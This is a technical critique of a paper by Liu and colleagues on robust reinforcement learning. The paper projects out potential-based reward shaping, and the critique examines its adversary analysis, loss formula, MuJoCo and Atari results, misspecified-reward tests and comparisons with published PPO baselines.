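An adversary that cannot calculate the worst reward directly can search for it by changing the reward in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the current policy's return fastest. Because return is linear in the reward, the policy's occupancy measure gives this direction.

In the three-state chain from the previous section, the return is xp + (1 − x)q + 0.9m, so its gradient with respect to (p, q, m) is (x, 1 − x, 0.9). Shaping moves the reward along (0.9, 0.9, −1), which is orthogonal to this gradient because 0.9x + 0.9(1 − x) − 0.9 = 0. An adversary with the exact gradient therefore never moves towards a duplicate. If a noisy estimate puts the last entry at 0.8, shaping seems to change the return by 0.1 per unit, and the adversary wastes part of its step moving in the shaping direction. Liu and colleagues argue that such errors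 produce a random walk among duplicates, so the adversary may settle on a reward that is hardly worse than the one it started from.

The argument requires the potential at the start state to be 0, but the paper's own two-action example does not meet this condition. In that example, the return is xr₁ + (1 − x)r₂, so lowering both rewards by 0.1 lowers the return by 0.1. When the policy mixes the two actions evenly, lowering both rewards equally is the steepest way to reduce the return, so an adversary that does this is working as intended.

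Whether the adversary drifts also depends on the kind of noise. In the chain, every complete run takes one of the two opening actions and then passes through the middle, so its discounted visits are (1, 0, 0.9) or (0, 1, 0.9). Shaping cancels exactly in both cases because the telescoping sum holds for each path, not just on average. An adversary that estimates the gradient from complete runs therefore will not drift, however few it uses. It will drift if it compares returns from separate batches of runs, or if it cuts runs short, because shaping does not cancel in a run that stops after one step with visits (1, 0, 0).

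### A grid with an explicit adversary

In the one direct test of this mechanism, Liu and colleagues compared an adversary that searched the whole uncertainty set with one that could move only in the directions left after removing shaping. They used MiniGrid, a toolkit for simple grid worlds. The agent starts in the top-left square and must reach the bottom-right one. The reward is −0.01 per step and 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.99. The uncertainty set is a coupled L2 ball of radius 5. In each of 300 rounds, the adversary took 20 gradient steps and then the policy updated.

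Both policies improved quickly at first. The policy trained against the standard adversary then levelled off, while the one trained against the restricted adversary kept improving and reached a substantially higher worst-case return. Throughout training, a significant share of the standard adversary's updates lay along shaping directions, compared with a share near zero, by construction, for the restricted adversary.

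The worst reward in this set can be computed without a search. Gadot and colleagues derived a closed form for any coupled L2 ball with known transitions, and here it gives the base reward minus 5μ/‖μ‖₂, where μ is the occupancy measure. Even a plain gradient search should find this reward quickly, because the gradient stays the same as long as the policy does. On a 5 × 5 grid, a policy that follows one shortest path to the goal has ‖μ‖₂ ≈ 2.73 before it arrives. With the published step size of 0.5, an adversary that starts from the base reward moves about 1.37 per step in a straight line and reaches the exact worst reward in four steps, so twenty steps are more than enough.

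The uncertainty set in the same example is large. The policy earns about 0.86 under the base reward, and the adversary can subtract 5 × 2.73 ≈ 13.7 from that.

With exact gradients and a start potential of 0, the gradient has no shaping component to remove, so the two adversaries would take identical steps and the policies would be identical. The reported gap must therefore have another cause. Liu and colleagues point to the limited number of adversary steps, the step size and noise from the randomised policy. But in a known, deterministic grid, one can calculate a randomised policy's occupancy measure exactly.

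The definition of the removed directions may also explain the result. One formula in the paper's appendix fixes the start potential at 0, while another removes the shaping terms of all potentials, including those that lower every reward by the same amount. Under the second formula, some of the "wasted" updates would actually lower the return. The restricted adversary could not make those updates, so it would be weaker, and the measured worst-case returns would be higher for that reason alone. It is unclear from the published description which formula the experiment used.

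### Searching a set made of thin strips

Explicit search matters more when the set is irregular and no formula gives the worst reward. Liu and colleagues calculate the effect of projection for such cases but do not test it experimentally. They return to the two-action example and let the set consist of thin diagonal strips, with the difference r₁ − r₂ almost fixed within each strip. One strip is 0.02 wide in that difference and about 0.8 long. They estimate that locating the worst reward to within 0.001 takes 0.02/0.001 = 20 trials after projection and 0.02 × 0.8/0.001² = 16,000 before it.

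The larger figure is based on a search that must cover the strip evenly in both dimensions, but random search, one of the methods they mention, doesn't have to. If only the difference matters, a random point in the strip and a random point on the projected line each have roughly a 5% chance of falling within 0.001 of the worst end, so either search needs about 59 trials for a 95% chance of success. A search over an even grid would gain much more from projection.

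Only the difference between the two rewards matters for regret. Worst-case return also depends on their level, because moving down the strip lowers both rewards. Under that criterion, projection removes the direction that is most useful for the adversary to search.

### The algorithm for larger tasks

For larger tasks, Liu and colleagues use the equivalence between penalties and reward sets to avoid an adversary altogether. Each round of training has four steps:

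1. Run the current policy and record a batch of states, actions and rewards.
2. Adjust a small neural network that represents the potential Φ, so that the rewards left after subtracting its shaping term have as low a discrepancy as possible. The discrepancy is the log-sum-exp measure that defines the entropy or KL set.
3. Replace each recorded reward r with r − (γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)).
4. Update the policy on the new rewards with PPO, including the usual entropy or KL penalty.

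The potential network has two layers of 256 units and takes five or ten gradient steps per round. Since steps 2 and 3 only change the recorded rewards, the method works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. It adds 10 to 30 minutes, or roughly 10% to 25%, to runs that otherwise last from 50 minutes to over five hours.

The convergence proof assumes that the loss in step 2 is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for neural networks and call the algorithm "an approximate implementation inspired by theory". Under the same assumption, their bound on the error in the projected reward shrinks with roughly the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many runs.

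### Results on eight tasks

Five of the eight tasks involve simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, two are Atari games, and one is turning a pen with a robot hand. The baseline is PPO with the same penalty but no projection. Scores are measured with the environment's original reward and averaged over five seeds, with 100 test episodes per policy.

| Task | Entropy penalty, without → with projection | Gain | KL penalty, without → with projection | Gain |
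|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 → 3,215 | 10.7% | 2,882 → 3,249 | 12.7% |
| Walker2d | 2,862 → 3,386 | 18.3% | 2,677 → 3,577 | 33.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 → 1,626 | 17.2% | 1,583 → 3,288 | 107.7% |
| Humanoid | 463 → 506 | 9.2% | 373 → 418 | 12.2% |
| Reacher | −5.98 → −4.88 | 18.4% | −5.88 → −5.17 | 12.1% |
| Seaquest | 604 → 832 | 37.7% | 616 → 840 | 36.4% |
| Pong | 14.4 → 16.1 | 12.2% | 15.2 → 17.9 | 17.3% |
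| Adroit Pen | 4,240 → 5,085 | 19.9% | 4,434 → 6,087 | 37.3% |

All 16 comparisons favour projection, and in 12 of them the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Chance is a poor explanation for that.

The headline average gains of 17.6% and 39.0% are less informative because they are based on raw scores averaged across tasks with very different scales. HalfCheetah and Adroit Pen account for 69% of the average KL gain, while Pong and Reacher add almost nothing. The median gains are about 18% for the entropy penalty and 25% for the KL penalty.

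### The same objective, trained differently

If the projection is exact and the start potential is 0, every policy has the same return and the same penalty under the projected reward as under the original. PPO therefore maximises the same objective with or without projection, with the same best policy and the same worst-case guarantee. If PPO scores higher with projection, either the projected reward made the objective easier to optimise, or the projection was inexact and changed the objective.

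Rewards that rank policies identically can still affect training differently, because PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, so every state is worth 10. A new critic that predicts 0 everywhere is off by 10. A potential of −10 everywhere gives a shaping term of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Subtracting this term from the reward leaves 0 at every step, so the new critic's predictions are correct from the start.

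*PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper about recovering the prompts behind AI-generated images, proves the converse in an appendix. If the critic's predictions shift to match the potential, PPO makes exactly the same updates with and without shaping. Exact shaping can therefore affect PPO only when the critic's predictions have not shifted in this way.

Other research on shaping finds that such effects can go either way:

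- *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase it.
- *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed for a humanoid robot, although the shaped rewards were easier to tune.
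- *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes settings in which potential-based shaping often makes performance significantly worse.
- *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used a trading game with a known solution, so the potential could be the exact optimal value of each state. Over five matched pairs of PPO runs, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three pairs.

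Given this background, 16 gains out of 16 is striking. It suggests that either the learned potential is unusually well suited to PPO or the method does something besides shaping.

### What the potential network learns

The loss that Liu and colleagues print for step 2 makes the second explanation plausible. At each recorded state, it takes a log-sum-exp over 64 or 128 sampled actions of

r(s, a) − (γΦ(next state) − Φ(s)).

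The next state here is the one the agent actually reached, so it is the same for all the sampled actions. The shaping term is then a constant that comes out of the log-sum-exp. Summed over a run of T steps, these constants telescope, and the loss becomes

(a part that does not involve Φ) + Φ(first state) − γ^T Φ(last state).

The part of this loss that the network can influence does not depend on the reward, so minimising it simply lowers the potential of starting states and raises that of final states. Two small extra terms, one on the network's weights and one that pulls the start potential towards 0, limit these changes. The result would not be a canonical representative of the base reward.

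Subtracting the shaping term could also change the objective, because the published loss has no term to keep the potential at 0 where an episode ends. If the final potential is positive, the subtraction takes γ^T Φ(last state) from the return, which penalises short episodes most. Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid end an episode when the robot falls, so the agent would receive an extra penalty for falling. That may well help it learn to walk, but the benefit wouldn't come from removing duplicates. The penalty also cannot explain the doubled score on HalfCheetah, where episodes always run to their full length.

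One of the paper's own results suggests that the code differs from the printed formula. Liu and colleagues found that sampling too few actions hurt performance, and on Hopper, projection with only four sampled actions did worse than no projection. But in the printed loss, the number of sampled actions doesn't affect how the potential changes. If the code instead computes a separate next state for each sampled action, the reward stays in the loss and the objection no longer applies.

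### Training on a shifted reward

Higher scores on an unchanged reward are weak evidence of how well a method handles misspecification, so Liu and colleagues also trained four of the robots on a deliberately wrong reward. They added a random bonus whenever the original reward was zero or negative, which typically means the robot was not moving forward. They varied the mean of the bonus from test to test and scored the policies on the original reward. For Reacher, a robot arm, they instead moved the target at test time.

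The next table gives scores for the entropy penalty with a mean bonus of 3 or, for Reacher, a target moved by 0.1. It includes two controls: a projection that minimises squared rewards instead of log-sum-exp, and a potential network left at its random starting weights.

| Task | No projection | Log-sum-exp projection | L2 projection | Untrained potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,187 | 2,288 | 1,492 | 1,252 |
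| Walker2d | −260 | −188 | −199 | −226 |
| HalfCheetah | −314 | −138 | −145 | −362 |
| Humanoid | 379 | 446 | 474 | 338 |
| Reacher | −6.05 | −5.85 | −5.94 | −6.35 |

Including the KL runs, log-sum-exp projection beat no projection in all ten comparisons and L2 projection in nine. The untrained potential beat no projection in only three, so not just any shaping term improves training. But this result doesn't show whether the improvement came from removing duplicates or from choosing a helpful potential, because there is no reason to expect an untrained network to produce a helpful one.

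The L2 control chooses Φ to minimise the square of r − γΦ(next state) + Φ(state). Writing V for −Φ turns this into r + γV(next state) − V(state), the error that critics are commonly trained to reduce. L2 projection therefore fits a second critic and subtracts its predictions from the rewards, leaving a measure of how much better or worse each step went than expected. This is a well-understood way to make a reward easier to learn from. In all ten comparisons, L2 projection did better than leaving the rewards unprojected, without using an adversary.

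Both HalfCheetah policies have negative scores, apparently because they learned not to run. The baseline earned about 1.4 per step on the unshifted reward by running forward, but with a bonus of 3, it could earn more by not running. Over 1,000 steps, the two policies' scores of −314 and −138 come to −0.31 and −0.14 per step. If nearly all of those steps qualified for the bonus, the policies earned about 2.69 and 2.86 per step under the shifted reward, so the policy with projection was also better at the wrong task. That fits the explanation that projection makes optimisation easier, but a designer who wanted robustness would want the policy to run forward despite the bonus.

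The best evidence for a practical benefit comes from Hopper, where projection almost doubled the score and the robot still moved forward well. On Reacher, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

### Adding the removed term back

Liu and colleagues tested whether their gains might come from generic shaping. On Walker2d, using the entropy penalty and a shift of 3, they added back the shaping term that their method had removed, in stages. The score was −188 with none of the term restored, and it fell to −197, −207, −252 and −260 as they restored a quarter, half, three quarters and all of it.

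The trend shows that this term makes PPO's task harder, but not that duplicates were the cause. Each run used a single reward, with no set of rewards and no adversary choosing from one, so there was no redundancy to remove. A shaping term that slows PPO down would produce the same trend. The test also stops at the canonical reward. If subtracting more of the term raised the score further, the canonical reward would have no special advantage. All five policies also failed at the real task, on which the same method scores about 3,400 when the reward is not shifted.

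### Comparison with published PPO scores

Some of these baselines are sound, which matters because gains over a weak baseline would mean less. CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, the documentation for a set of reference implementations, lists average scores over three seeds of 2,383 on Hopper, 2,288 on Walker2d and 1,443 on HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues' baselines match or beat all three, apart from a slightly lower HalfCheetah score with the entropy penalty. Liu and colleagues' score of 3,288 on HalfCheetah is more than twice CleanRL's, so a poorly tuned baseline cannot explain that result.

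The other comparisons are less favourable to projection. On Humanoid, CleanRL reports 716 for plain PPO, compared with 506 and 418 with projection. On Pong, it reports 20.4, compared with 16.1 and 17.9. For Seaquest, SLM Lab's *Discrete Environment Benchmark* reports 1,715, about twice the best score with projection. Different amounts of training may explain part of these gaps, especially on Pong, where Liu and colleagues trained for only a million steps. But it remains unclear whether projection would still help a well-tuned agent on these tasks.

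Longer training might also shrink the gains. SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark* reports 4,379 for plain PPO on a newer version of Walker2d after 10 million steps, compared with 3,577 for projection after one million. If projection mainly speeds up learning, as the paper's learning curves suggest for several tasks, its lead would partly disappear once both methods converged.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be limited when the rewards in a set differ in ways other than shaping. The paper seems to have had no independent replication or published reply as of early December 2026, about a month after it appeared.
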